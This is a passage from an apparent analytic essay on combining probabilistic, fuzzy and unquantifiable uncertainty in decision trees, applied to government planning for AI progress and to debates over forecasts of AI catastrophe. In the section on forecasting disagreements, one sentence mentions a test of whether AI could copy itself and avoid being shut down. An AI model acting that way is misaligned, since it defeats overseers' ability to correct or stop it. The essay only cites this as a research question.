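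Officials whose probabilities fall on opposite sides of these thresholds, such as 0.1 and 0.5, still disagree about what to do, but they now know which probability to argue about. Disputes over AI policy often seem to be of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises its authors ran on a sudden arrival of AGI, in which participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought was left to act. At a July meeting reported in Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future*, 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations looked for steps worth taking in either of two very different futures. They found some common ground, such as using taxes and public procurement to share the gains from AI, but disagreed sharply about how likely each future was and how to finance the measures. People who disagree about the probabilities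 can still agree on a cheap measure that helps in both futures, but they will find it harder to agree on how much to spend on a measure that helps in only one.

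## Combining the three kinds in one tree

The government now has a probability for the pace of AI progress, rough figures for its losses, and no defensible probability that its institutions will adapt. Researchers in climate ethics, pollution control, nuclear safety and energy planning have built methods that combine some of these kinds of uncertainty, usually two at a time. Combining all three in a small tree takes little extra arithmetic, but the results are easier to misread than a single average.

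### Chance nodes and ambiguity nodes

Heitzig and Hiller designed their trees for judging responsibility, but a planner can use the same calculation. The planner starts with a strategy and then chooses a resolution, meaning one branch at every ambiguity node and one action for everybody else. Only the chance nodes remain open, so multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of the tip where it ends.

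Suppose the government waits and loses 40 units if progress is fast or 10 if it is slow. If institutions adapt, they halve either loss. The probability of a loss above 25 is then 0.6 if institutions do not adapt and 0 if they do. The calculation gives a separate probability for each case and does not average them.

Heitzig and Hiller treat other people's choices the same way as ambiguity. They argue that because people have free will, no belief about what others will do is reasonable enough to affect a judgment of responsibility. This fits the government's doubts about legislators not yet in office. Applied strictly, their argument would also rule out the 0.6 probability of fast progress, which depends on what AI companies decide. A planner with a record of past progress can sensibly keep that probability, even if a judge assigning blame should not.

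One requirement they discuss is that adding branches to an ambiguity node should never lower anyone's responsibility for what happens next, because otherwise people would have a reason to stay ignorant.

These trees cover probabilities and unquantifiable questions, but not fuzzy uncertainty. Each tip is either undesirable or not, so the planner would have to add losses separately, including any rough estimates of them.

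### Random and rough inputs together

The hybrid method combines probabilities with rough quantities. Dominique Guyonnet, of the French geological survey, and colleagues proposed it in 2003. Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, describe the steps:

1. Draw a value for each random input from its probability distribution.
2. Choose an alpha and take the alpha-cut of every rough input.
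3. Find the lowest and highest results that are possible with the drawn values and any values inside the cuts.
4. Repeat this for other alphas, which builds up a possibility distribution for the result.
5. Draw new random values and start again.

Each draw gives every event a possibility Π and a necessity N. In *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment*, Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet use evidence theory to summarise these across draws. They found that earlier summaries were too cautious because they mixed up randomness with imprecision. If draw i has probability pᵢ, the Belief in an event A is Σ pᵢNᵢ(A) and its Plausibility is Σ pᵢΠᵢ(A). These are the lower and upper bounds on the event's probability.

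Baudrit and Dubois tried this on a former ironworks in the south of France, where the soil held tens of grams of lead per kilogram. A consulting company had proposed cleaning it to 300 milligrams per kilogram. Children living there would still swallow some soil, and the World Health Organization's limit was 3.5 micrograms of lead a day per kilogram of body weight. The analysts had enough data to give body weight a probability distribution, with a mean of 17.4 kg. For three other inputs they had only rough knowledge:

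| Rough input | Certain range | Most plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Lead left in the soil (mg/kg) | 40 to 500 | 300 |
| Soil a child swallows (mg/day) | 20 to 300 | 50 to 200 |
| Indoor fraction of contaminated soil swallowed | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

When Baudrit and Dubois gave every input a probability distribution and assumed the inputs were independent, they calculated a 30 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. The hybrid method and three related methods showed that the chance could be much higher. The dose is proportional to the amount of soil swallowed, which can vary fourfold within its most plausible range. Independent random draws seldom make several inputs high at once, so the ordinary simulation gives a bad combination a low probability, although nobody has evidence that it is rare.

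Baudrit and Dubois recommended a stricter target than 300. The case does not clearly show that the hybrid method is better, because a 30 per cent chance of giving children too much lead would worry most regulators anyway.

An example by Dubois and Guyonnet shows more clearly how the method could affect a decision. In the example, drinking water contains a solvent suspected of causing cancer, and the limit is one extra cancer per 100,000 people. Ordinary simulation gave a 95 per cent probability that the risk was below the limit, while the hybrid method gave a range of 62 to 100 per cent. A regulator might accept the first result but hesitate over the second. The figures were partly invented for illustration.

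Both examples cover probabilities and rough estimates. Neither has decision nodes or a question without probabilities.

### A nuclear accident tree

*A Combined Monte Carlo and Possibilistic Approach to Uncertainty Propagation* (Baraldi and Zio, 2008) applies the hybrid method to an event tree, which has chance nodes but no decision nodes. The tree describes what could happen at a nuclear power station in Taiwan if the control rods fail to shut down the reactor. Pumps, valves and operators may then work or fail, giving 23 possible sequences of events. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities along its path.

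There were enough data on 11 hardware failures to give each failure's probability a distribution. For four human errors, four experts supplied possibility distributions instead. Baraldi and Zio drew 1,000 sets of hardware probabilities and used 20 alpha-cuts for each. They then repeated the analysis with everything converted to probabilities, and again with everything converted to fuzzy numbers. The table shows the 95 per cent upper limit for the probability of a severe accident:

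| Treatment | Upper limit, in chances per billion |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 38 to 195 |
| All probabilities | 109 |
| All fuzzy numbers | 4 to 400 |

The hybrid range comes entirely from the human errors, so an analyst who wants a narrower range knows to study those errors. The fuzzy range is wider because the conversion discarded much of the hardware data.

Conversion to probabilities made a larger difference to one of the sequences, in which operators lower the reactor's pressure by hand. The experts regarded any probability from 0.1 to 1 that the operators would fail as fully possible. If failure is certain, the sequence cannot happen. The hybrid method therefore put the chance that the sequence's probability was below one in ten trillion only somewhere between 0 and 1. After conversion, this chance became 0.005. The conversion had spread the experts' ignorance over the whole range, so nearly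 certain failure received a probability of only about 0.01, although nobody had supplied evidence for this figure or for the 0.005.

This tree also combines only probabilities and rough estimates, although a range from 0.1 to 1 is almost as uninformative as an ambiguity node. The rough estimates are of branch probabilities, whereas in the government's tree they are of the losses at the tips. *Probability and possibility based representations of uncertainty in fault tree analysis* made a similar comparison for fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. It concluded that the right method depends on the purpose of the analysis, and that possibility-based methods needed more research before analysts could use them routinely.

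### Energy plans with intervals and fuzzy goals

*IFTEM*, an "interval-fuzzy two-stage stochastic" model for energy planning, accepts fuzzy numbers, probability distributions and intervals. Its developers applied it to a hypothetical region.

*Optimization of Ecological Water Replenishment Scheme*, about a nature reserve in north-east China, gives the equations for a method of this type. The planner makes some decisions before a random event and corrects them afterwards, and every event has a probability. The computer then looks for the plan with the highest satisfaction level λ, between 0 and 1, subject to two main conditions:

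- benefit − average cost of corrections ≥ f⁺ − (1 − λ)(f⁺ − f⁻)
- resources used ≤ b⁻ + (1 − λ)(b⁺ − b⁻)

Here f⁻ and f⁺ are the lowest and highest values of the goal, and b⁻ and b⁺ are the strictest and loosest limits on resources. Suppose the goal runs from 100 to 200 and the limit on water from 50 to 60. A plan with λ = 0.7 must achieve at least 170 and use at most 53. If prices or other inputs are intervals, the computer solves the problem once with the favourable ends and once with the unfavourable ends, and reports a range.

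In these equations, λ measures how well a plan meets flexible goals and limits, not how much anyone knows about the future. The intervals do represent rough knowledge, but they do not rank the values in them by plausibility.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Stochastic Inexact Robust Model for Regional Energy System Management*, planned electricity for the Chinese city of Zibo using intervals and probabilities but no fuzzy part. Their model also penalises plans whose later costs vary a lot between scenarios. Like the water model, it assigns every scenario a probability, so it has no ambiguity node for scenarios whose probability a planner cannot defend.

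### The government's tree in full

The prepare-or-wait tree includes all three kinds of uncertainty. As before, the probability of fast progress is 0.6, and preparing costs 10 units and cuts any loss to a quarter of its size. The losses from waiting are now known only roughly. If institutions do not adapt, the lowest, most plausible and highest values are 20, 40 and 90 if progress is fast, and 0, 10 and 20 if it is slow. If institutions adapt, they halve any loss, whether or not the government has prepared.

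The ambiguity node for adaptation goes at the root, and the planner solves the rest of the tree once for each of the node's two branches. The government has to make the same choice on both branches because it does not know which one it is on.

The planner next averages the loss over the pace of progress. For each alpha, the planner takes the cut of both losses and averages the low ends and the high ends separately, with weights of 0.6 for fast progress and 0.4 for slow. At an alpha of 0.5, the loss is 30 to 65 if progress is fast and 5 to 15 if it is slow, so the average is 20 to 45. Over all alphas, the average loss is a triangle with values 12, 28 and 62. *Decision making under uncertainty in energy systems* (2019) describes a similar calculation but finishes by turning the triangle into one number, which the government should not do yet.

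Without adaptation, preparing saves three-quarters of the average loss, less 10. With adaptation there is only half as much to lose, so it saves three-eighths of the original loss, less 10:

| Institutions | Lowest saving | Most plausible saving | Highest saving | Necessity that preparing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not adapt | −1 | 11 | 36.5 | 0.92 |
| Adapt | −5.5 | 0.5 | 13.25 | 0.08 |

As in the earlier example, the necessities depend on where the saving crosses zero. Without adaptation, it crosses zero one-twelfth of the way from −1 to 11, and with adaptation, it does so eleven-twelfths of the way from −5.5 to 0.5.

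Preparing is therefore a fairly safe choice if institutions will not adapt. If they do, preparing roughly breaks even at the most plausible losses, and waiting would be better if losses were slightly smaller.

A planner who wanted one number per node might give adaptation a probability of 0.5 and use only the most plausible losses. The average saving would then be 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. That looks comfortable for a programme costing 10, but the average doesn't show that 5.5 of the 5.75 comes from the branch where institutions do not adapt.

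The tree can also show when the unquantifiable question matters. If the average loss without adaptation is L and the probability of adaptation is q, the saving is 0.75L(1 − q/2) − 10. Setting this to zero gives the probability above which waiting is better:

| Average loss if institutions do not adapt | When waiting is better |
|---|---|
| Below 13.3 | Always |
| 15 | If adaptation is likelier than 0.22 |
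| 20 | If adaptation is likelier than 2/3 |
| 25 | If adaptation is likelier than 0.93 |
| Above 26.7 | Never |

The most plausible average loss, 28, is just inside the last row. If economists could show that the loss will be at least 27, the government could decide without forecasting its institutions. It might therefore do better to fund research on the losses than another panel on how courts and regulators will behave.

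If no such research is possible, the government still needs a decision rule. Over the full ranges, the maximum regret is 5.5 for preparing and 36.5 for waiting. The highest average cost is 25.5 for preparing and 62 for waiting. Both minimax regret and the worst-case rule therefore favour preparing, but they rely on the ends of the triangle, which the economist thinks barely possible.

### Paying on average and paying in the end

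The necessities of 0.92 and 0.08 concern whether preparing pays on average over fast and slow progress. Officials may also want to know how likely it is that the programme will turn out to have been worth its cost. The hybrid method answers that question by treating each pace separately:

| Institutions | Fast: necessity and possibility that it pays | Slow: necessity and possibility that it pays | Belief | Plausibility |
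|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not adapt | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Adapt | 0.67 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For example, if institutions adapt and progress is fast, preparing saves between −2.5 and 23.75, most plausibly 5, and the necessity that the saving is positive is 0.67. If progress is slow, the saving cannot be positive, so the necessity is 0. The probabilities of fast and slow progress are 0.6 and 0.4, so the Belief that the saving is positive is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4.

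So without adaptation, preparing is very probably worthwhile on average, but there may be a 40 per cent chance that it looks like a waste afterwards, as fire insurance can. A government that expects voters to judge it by the outcome should explain this in advance.

The same tree can include a vague term. Suppose readers judge that a loss of 40 counts as "severe disruption" to degree 0.8, a loss of 20 to degree 0.3, and a loss of 10 or less not at all. With the most plausible losses, the probability of severe disruption if the government waits is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 without adaptation and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with it. The planner should report these two results separately.

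### One alpha for several estimates

Using the same alpha for both losses again assumes a link between the sources of the estimates, which is reasonable when both come from one person using one method. Any pair of values inside the two cuts is still allowed, so the shared alpha does not mean that both losses will be high together.

If the two estimates came from unrelated sources, the planner could draw a separate random alpha for each. The lower bound on the probability that preparing pays on average would then rise from 0.92 to 0.98 without adaptation and fall from 0.08 to 0.02 with it. If nobody knows how the sources are related, the lower bound is 0.89 without adaptation and 0 with it. These changes would not affect the government's choice, but they could matter in a tree with many rough inputs.

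Baudrit and Dubois show how to find the lowest and highest probability of each event under any dependence between the quantities, by solving an optimisation problem for each event. They also warn against the common shortcut of combining probability boxes two at a time. With three quantities, this can amount to assuming that the second falls whenever the first rises, the third falls whenever the second rises, and the first falls whenever the third rises. These conditions cannot all hold, because the first two make the first and third quantities rise together. In their example, the shortcut gives an upper probability of 1 for an event whose probability cannot exceed 0.75.

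Ignoring known links between quantities can also mislead. Rodríguez Matas (2025), in *Robust Decision-Making for Long-Term Energy Transitions*, points out that oil, gas and coal prices tend to move together, while most energy models let them vary independently. Using correlations from past data significantly changed the robust strategies in a national case study. In the government's tree, losses under fast and slow progress probably share some causes, such as how easily workers can change jobs, but there are no past data to measure that link.

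### The order of the nodes

With the ambiguity node at the root, institutions either adapt or fail to adapt regardless of the pace of progress. If the node comes after the chance node, they might adapt when progress is slow and fail when it is fast, which seems quite likely, and there are four resolutions instead of two. With the most plausible losses, preparing reduces the average loss by 11 if institutions never adapt, 9.5 if they adapt only to slow progress, 2 if they adapt only to fast progress, and 0.5 if they always adapt. The smallest reduction is still 0.5, so a cautious government would still prepare.

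In other trees, the order can reverse the choice. Suppose preparing means paying for a new agency, which a future parliament will design for either emergencies or routine supervision. Nobody can defend a probability for either design.

| Design | Saving if progress is fast (0.6) | Saving if progress is slow (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Routine supervision | −5 | 12 | 1.8 |

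If parliament must choose the design before it knows the pace, the average saving is at least 1.8, so a government that judges by the lowest average will pay for the agency. If parliament chooses afterwards, it could choose badly in both cases. The lowest average is then 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7, so the government will not pay.

Heitzig and Hiller discuss a requirement called Independence of Ambiguity Timing, under which moving an ambiguity node ahead of a chance node should not change the assessment. Only some of their measures of responsibility satisfy it. Moving the node requires copying the rest of the tree for every branch, which preserves the four combinations. A planner who redraws the tree with only two branches at the front adds the assumption that parliament will choose the same design at either pace.

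Moving an ambiguity node ahead of a decision node needs similar care. Heitzig and Hiller link the copies of the decision node to show that the person choosing cannot tell them apart. Without that link, the tree would let the government prepare only when institutions were going to fail. At an average loss of 20, this plan would appear to save 5 units in one case and avoid a loss of 2.5 in the other, but the government could not carry it out because it would not know which case it was in.

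Even a correctly drawn tree can produce a plan, such as the regulator for state programmes, that a cautious government later abandons. The planner should therefore also check the choice at each later node.

### Converting everything to one scale

The saving of 5.75 depends on how the planner turned rough estimates into numbers. Baraldi and Zio's conversion rescales each triangle into a probability distribution of the same shape. The mean loss under fast progress is then (20 + 40 + 90)/3 = 50, not 40, because the triangle extends further above 40 than below it. The average loss rises from 28 to 34, and the saving at even odds of adaptation rises from 5.75 to about 9.1. Both savings are equally defensible, but a reader who saw only one could not tell.

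Conversion in the other direction also loses information. An energy planner could represent adaptation as an interval, from half the loss remaining to all of it. The saving would then range from −5.5 to 36.5, and readers could not tell which part of that range came from institutions. When Baraldi and Zio converted the hardware data to fuzzy numbers, they cut off values below the 5th percentile and above the 95th. They acknowledged that this ignores extreme values and is not a cautious choice for risk analysis.

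Someone may still need a single figure in order to decide. Dubois and Guyonnet recommend keeping the kinds of uncertainty apart until the end and then letting the decision-maker choose how much weight to give the optimistic and pessimistic bounds. They call the result a confidence index. In the drinking-water example, they gave the optimistic bound one-third of the weight and got a confidence of 80 per cent that the risk was below the limit. (Their method averages the levels of risk at each probability. Averaging the probabilities of 62 and 100 per cent directly would have given about 75.)

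Gaweł, Rębiasz and Paliński (2025), in *Integrating Probability and Possibility Theory*, follow the same order when valuing investments that a firm can change later. Their simulation produces a probability box for the project's value, and they offer three ways to turn the box into a single distribution afterwards.

Dubois and Guyonnet acknowledge that the weight of one-third is subjective, and a critic could object that it is no easier to defend than a probability for each rough input. They answer that the decision-maker can see both bounds before applying the weight, and can collect more data if the bounds are too far apart. With early conversion, nobody can separate real variation from ignorance in the final result. That seems a good reason to convert late, although converting late does not make the final figure more accurate.

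### When the answer is too wide

A regulator who requires 90 per cent confidence cannot decide from a range of 62 to 100 per cent. The government has the same difficulty if institutions adapt, because the saving could be anywhere from −5.5 to 13.25, so either option could be better. Adding more rough inputs usually widens the range. For example, if the cost of preparing could be anywhere from 8 to 18, the lowest saving without adaptation would fall from −1 to −9.

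More data would help, but for some of these questions there is none to collect. Another approach is to use different rules for different uncertainties. For energy systems, Rodríguez Matas strictly protects plans against uncertainties that could make them unworkable, such as demand exceeding supply, and handles uncertainties about cost with minimax regret. The government could similarly require hospitals and courts to keep working in every listed future, then use regret to choose among the remaining strategies. Planners have to justify which rule they apply to each uncertainty, and a strict requirement may leave no affordable strategy.

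### When the tree grows

The government's tree is small enough for a planner to solve by hand, but the number of scenarios multiplies with every period, as it did for the investor choosing between funds. If a tree had twenty two-way ambiguity nodes that could all be reached, they could be resolved in more than a million ways, and the planner might have to solve the tree for each one.

Rough inputs multiply the computation again, because a thousand random draws with 20 alpha-cuts each require 20,000 pairs of lowest and highest results. These are easy to find if the result always rises or always falls as each input increases, as in the government's tree. Otherwise the computer has to search for them inside every cut.

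In *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty*, Chojnacki, Baccou and Destercke (2007) found that the existing methods required too much computation for complex nuclear safety models. They reduced the computation by settling part of the decision before the simulation, so that the computer does not have to calculate everything a decision-maker might ask for. As a result, a new question may require a new simulation.

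Standard software does not remove these difficulties. Pachón-García and colleagues generate scenario trees with probabilities on the nodes, so a planner with ambiguity nodes would have to run such a model once for each way of resolving those nodes and compare the results outside the model.

*Resilient Grid Hardening against Multiple Hazards* (2026) uses pruning to keep its trees manageable. A planner can also prune an ambiguity node if none of its branches could change the choice. If the average loss is certain to exceed 26.7, the government can drop the question about its institutions from this decision. It may have to restore the question when it decides how large the programme should be.

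## Whether a mixed representation is more honest about AI

A mixed tree takes more work to build and to read than a single number. People who think the work worthwhile usually say that the tree is more honest, but they can mean different things by that:

- The forecast claims no more than the evidence supports.
- Events can show that it was wrong.
- Readers understand it as its author meant it.
- It leads to choices that its author would defend.

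These tests can conflict. A forecaster who says that anything could happen claims no more than the evidence supports, but no event could show the forecast was wrong.

To compare the forms, suppose the government waits and wants to publish a forecast of its losses. As before, the loss is 40 units if progress is fast (probability 0.6) and 10 if it is slow, and adaptation halves either loss. An adviser suggests a probability of 0.5 for adaptation but has no particular evidence for that figure.

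| Form | What the government publishes |
|---|---|
| Single number | The probability of a loss above 25 is 0.3. |
| Full distribution | The loss will be 40 (probability 0.3), 20 (0.3), 10 (0.2) or 5 (0.2). |
| Mixed tree | The probability of a loss above 25 is 0.6 if institutions do not adapt and 0 if they do. Nobody can defend a probability for adaptation. |

### What the evidence supports

The best-known argument against numerical estimates of AI risk concerns the first test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when such probabilities were getting more public attention than ever. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises an expert panel at the Forecasting Research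 Institute, which studies how well people predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction. People have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but these provide no information about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

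A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction by AI before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more.

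Defenders of forecasting reply that every event is unique in some way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) say in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that uniqueness depends on how one defines the class of similar cases. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation and a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think extinction by AI is far less like any past event than a Greek exit would have been, which is hard to dispute.

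Data can partly settle how much precision the evidence supports. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, doubted that the difference between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance reflects anything more than the analyst's conviction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested such doubts on 888,328 forecasts about world politics, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. If the extra precision had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores, and might have improved them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

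| Bands | Wording with about this precision | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | US intelligence agencies' official terms, such as "likely" | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| 2 | "We assess", "we judge" | 31.4% | 562% |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. A forecast of 0.98 for an event that happens scores 0.0004. With three bands, the forecast becomes 0.83 and scores 0.028, about 70 times as much. The median increase for superforecasters with three bands was 55 per cent.

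These results support using precise probabilities at chance nodes for which forecasters have a track record. They are weak evidence about the year 2100, because people made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. But they give a reason not to use coarse words just because a subject is uncertain. Rounding forecasts to three bands would turn both 0.001 and 0.25 into 0.17, which would hide the difference between people who dismiss AI catastrophe and people who fear it.

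A forecast can also claim less than the evidence supports. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are useful evidence. Such rules help people with different starting opinions agree, but the process is slow. In 1896, the scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions, and Cotra reckons that a scientific consensus took about another eighty years.

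Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy with their essay. If governments relaxed their standards of evidence, Cotra would expect vaccine bans sooner than careful AI regulation. But waiting for scientific proof about AI could be fatal, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In an experiment by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out. Cotra still hopes scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

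By the first test, the government's single number implies too much knowledge, because the adviser had no evidence for the 0.5. The full distribution has the same problem, even though it looks more candid, because all four of its probabilities depend on the 0.5. The mixed tree omits the 0.5 and keeps the 0.6, which a measured trend supports.

A forecaster using the tree can still claim more than the evidence supports, for example by assuming that adaptation always halves the loss. The forecaster can also leave out weak evidence that should be included. If a country's regulators coped well with two earlier technologies, a range such as 0.3 to 0.9 for the probability of adaptation would reflect that evidence better than no probability.

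### A disagreement that eight weeks of argument did not settle

If people's probabilities of catastrophe mainly reflected evidence, sharing that evidence should bring their estimates closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an attempt to do this in April and May 2023 with the two groups that Lohn later compared. One group consisted of 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The other consisted of 11 people concerned about AI, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with knowledge of AI. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

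The participants debated on a forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

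Exercises of this kind often do little to change people's beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and most of the others said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
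|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause the deaths of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI displace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

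Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only 1.2 points.

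Some of the remaining disagreement came from beliefs that go well beyond AI, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

An ordinary probability tree, with a node for each question, could display most of this. The reason to leave some branches without probabilities is that eight weeks of evidence and argument had little effect on either group's general outlook. A planner could place "the sceptics' view of change" and "the concerned group's view" at an ambiguity node and report the risk under each. A minister would then see that the choice of outlook matters more than any fact likely to emerge by 2030.

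But a probability may still be defensible when disagreement persists. One group may have judged the evidence better, and a planner who treats both groups' estimates as equally arbitrary would then discard the better judgment. According to Lohn, though, the researchers themselves wrote in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 that alternatives to probability, including Belief and Plausibility, should get more weight in future.

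### Showing that a forecast was wrong

Forecasters mainly object to vague language because nobody can correct it. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that most published forecasts describe events loosely and use vague words for certainty, while researchers generally need clear events and numbers to measure accuracy. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus raises the same concern in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. According to a summary, the reply argues that probabilities let people track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning.

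Yet a precise probability of extinction is no easier to correct. In a Financial Times column in September 2026, Tim Harford described Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford noted that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast of human extinction.

A good record on other questions may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never announces a figure below 1 per cent. This forecaster would greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. Yet they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by Brier score.

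That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores differently. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 on events with true probabilities below 1 per cent. A quicker check uses 300 unrelated events. If someone gives each a probability of 1 per cent and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because if they were correct, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

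Exaggerated risk estimates can therefore be detected in fields with hundreds of comparable cases, such as industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about extinction by AI, which has no comparable cases.

One partial solution is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harm from AI. The harms range from a thousand deaths, or a billion pounds of damage, to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of the worst outcome below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, although a system could be accurate about those and still be wrong about the largest.

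The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 short-range questions from the 2022 tournament whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so the results do not yet give a reader any reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent.

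A full distribution is the easiest form to test because it gives a probability for every threshold or deadline. By November, long before most of the dates it forecast, critics could see that the AI Futures Project's model had given too little weight to rapid acceleration.

Ranges of probability are harder to score than single probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a precise belief gets the best expected score only by reporting that belief. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives a single real number can do the same for imprecise forecasts. Singh, Chau and Muandet prove a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025). To see why it holds, suppose one forecaster believes the probability is exactly 0.6, and another can say only that it is between 0.5 and 0.7.

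1. The rule must not tempt the first forecaster to report the range. If the true probability is 0.6, reporting "0.6" must therefore have at least as good an expected score as reporting the range.
2. The rule must not tempt the second forecaster to report "0.6". The range must therefore do at least as well as "0.6" under every probability it contains, including 0.6.
3. It follows that the two reports have the same expected score if the true probability is 0.6.
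4. The range from 0 to 1 also contains 0.6, so the same argument applies to it. A forecaster who is sure of 0.6 gains nothing by saying so instead of "anything from 0 to 1".

Singh and colleagues show that the only rules left are those that give every report the same score. Simpler ideas clearly fail. If judges scored a range by its most accurate member, everyone would report 0 to 1. If they used its least accurate member, nobody would report a range, because "0.5 to 0.7" would score 0.25 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not, both worse than the 0.16 and 0.36 that "0.6" would score.

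Singh and colleagues propose a way round this in which the forecast's user chooses at random how to interpret it. In a simplified version, the forecaster reports both ends of a range. The government then draws a random weight, uses it to average the two ends, and scores the result. With a weight of one-quarter on the lower end, "0.5 to 0.7" becomes 0.65. The forecaster knows how the government will draw the weight but not its value. Only the true range gives the right average for every possible weight, so the forecaster does best by reporting it.

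This method works only if forecasters are willing to judge their own prospects by the same random weights. A forecaster who thinks no weighting of the range is justified might refuse. The government would also have to let chance decide how cautiously it reads a forecast, which would be hard to explain to voters. The method also doesn't help if the event is decades away.

A mixed tree avoids some of these difficulties because much of it consists of ordinary conditional probabilities. If institutions fail to adapt, judges can score the government's 0.6 in the usual way. If institutions adapt and the loss is still above 25, the forecast of 0 was wrong. Outcomes across many cases can also be evidence against a range. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to 0.7 to each of 100 unrelated events and only 40 happen, the forecasts were probably too high, because even at 0.5 the chance of 40 or fewer is below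 3 per cent.

But nobody can score a forecaster for declining to give a probability. Forecasters worried about their reputations could use ambiguity nodes for every difficult question and never be wrong about any of them. Single numbers and full distributions are better in this respect because people can score them, at least for events they will live to see.

### What readers understand

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in a written report only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

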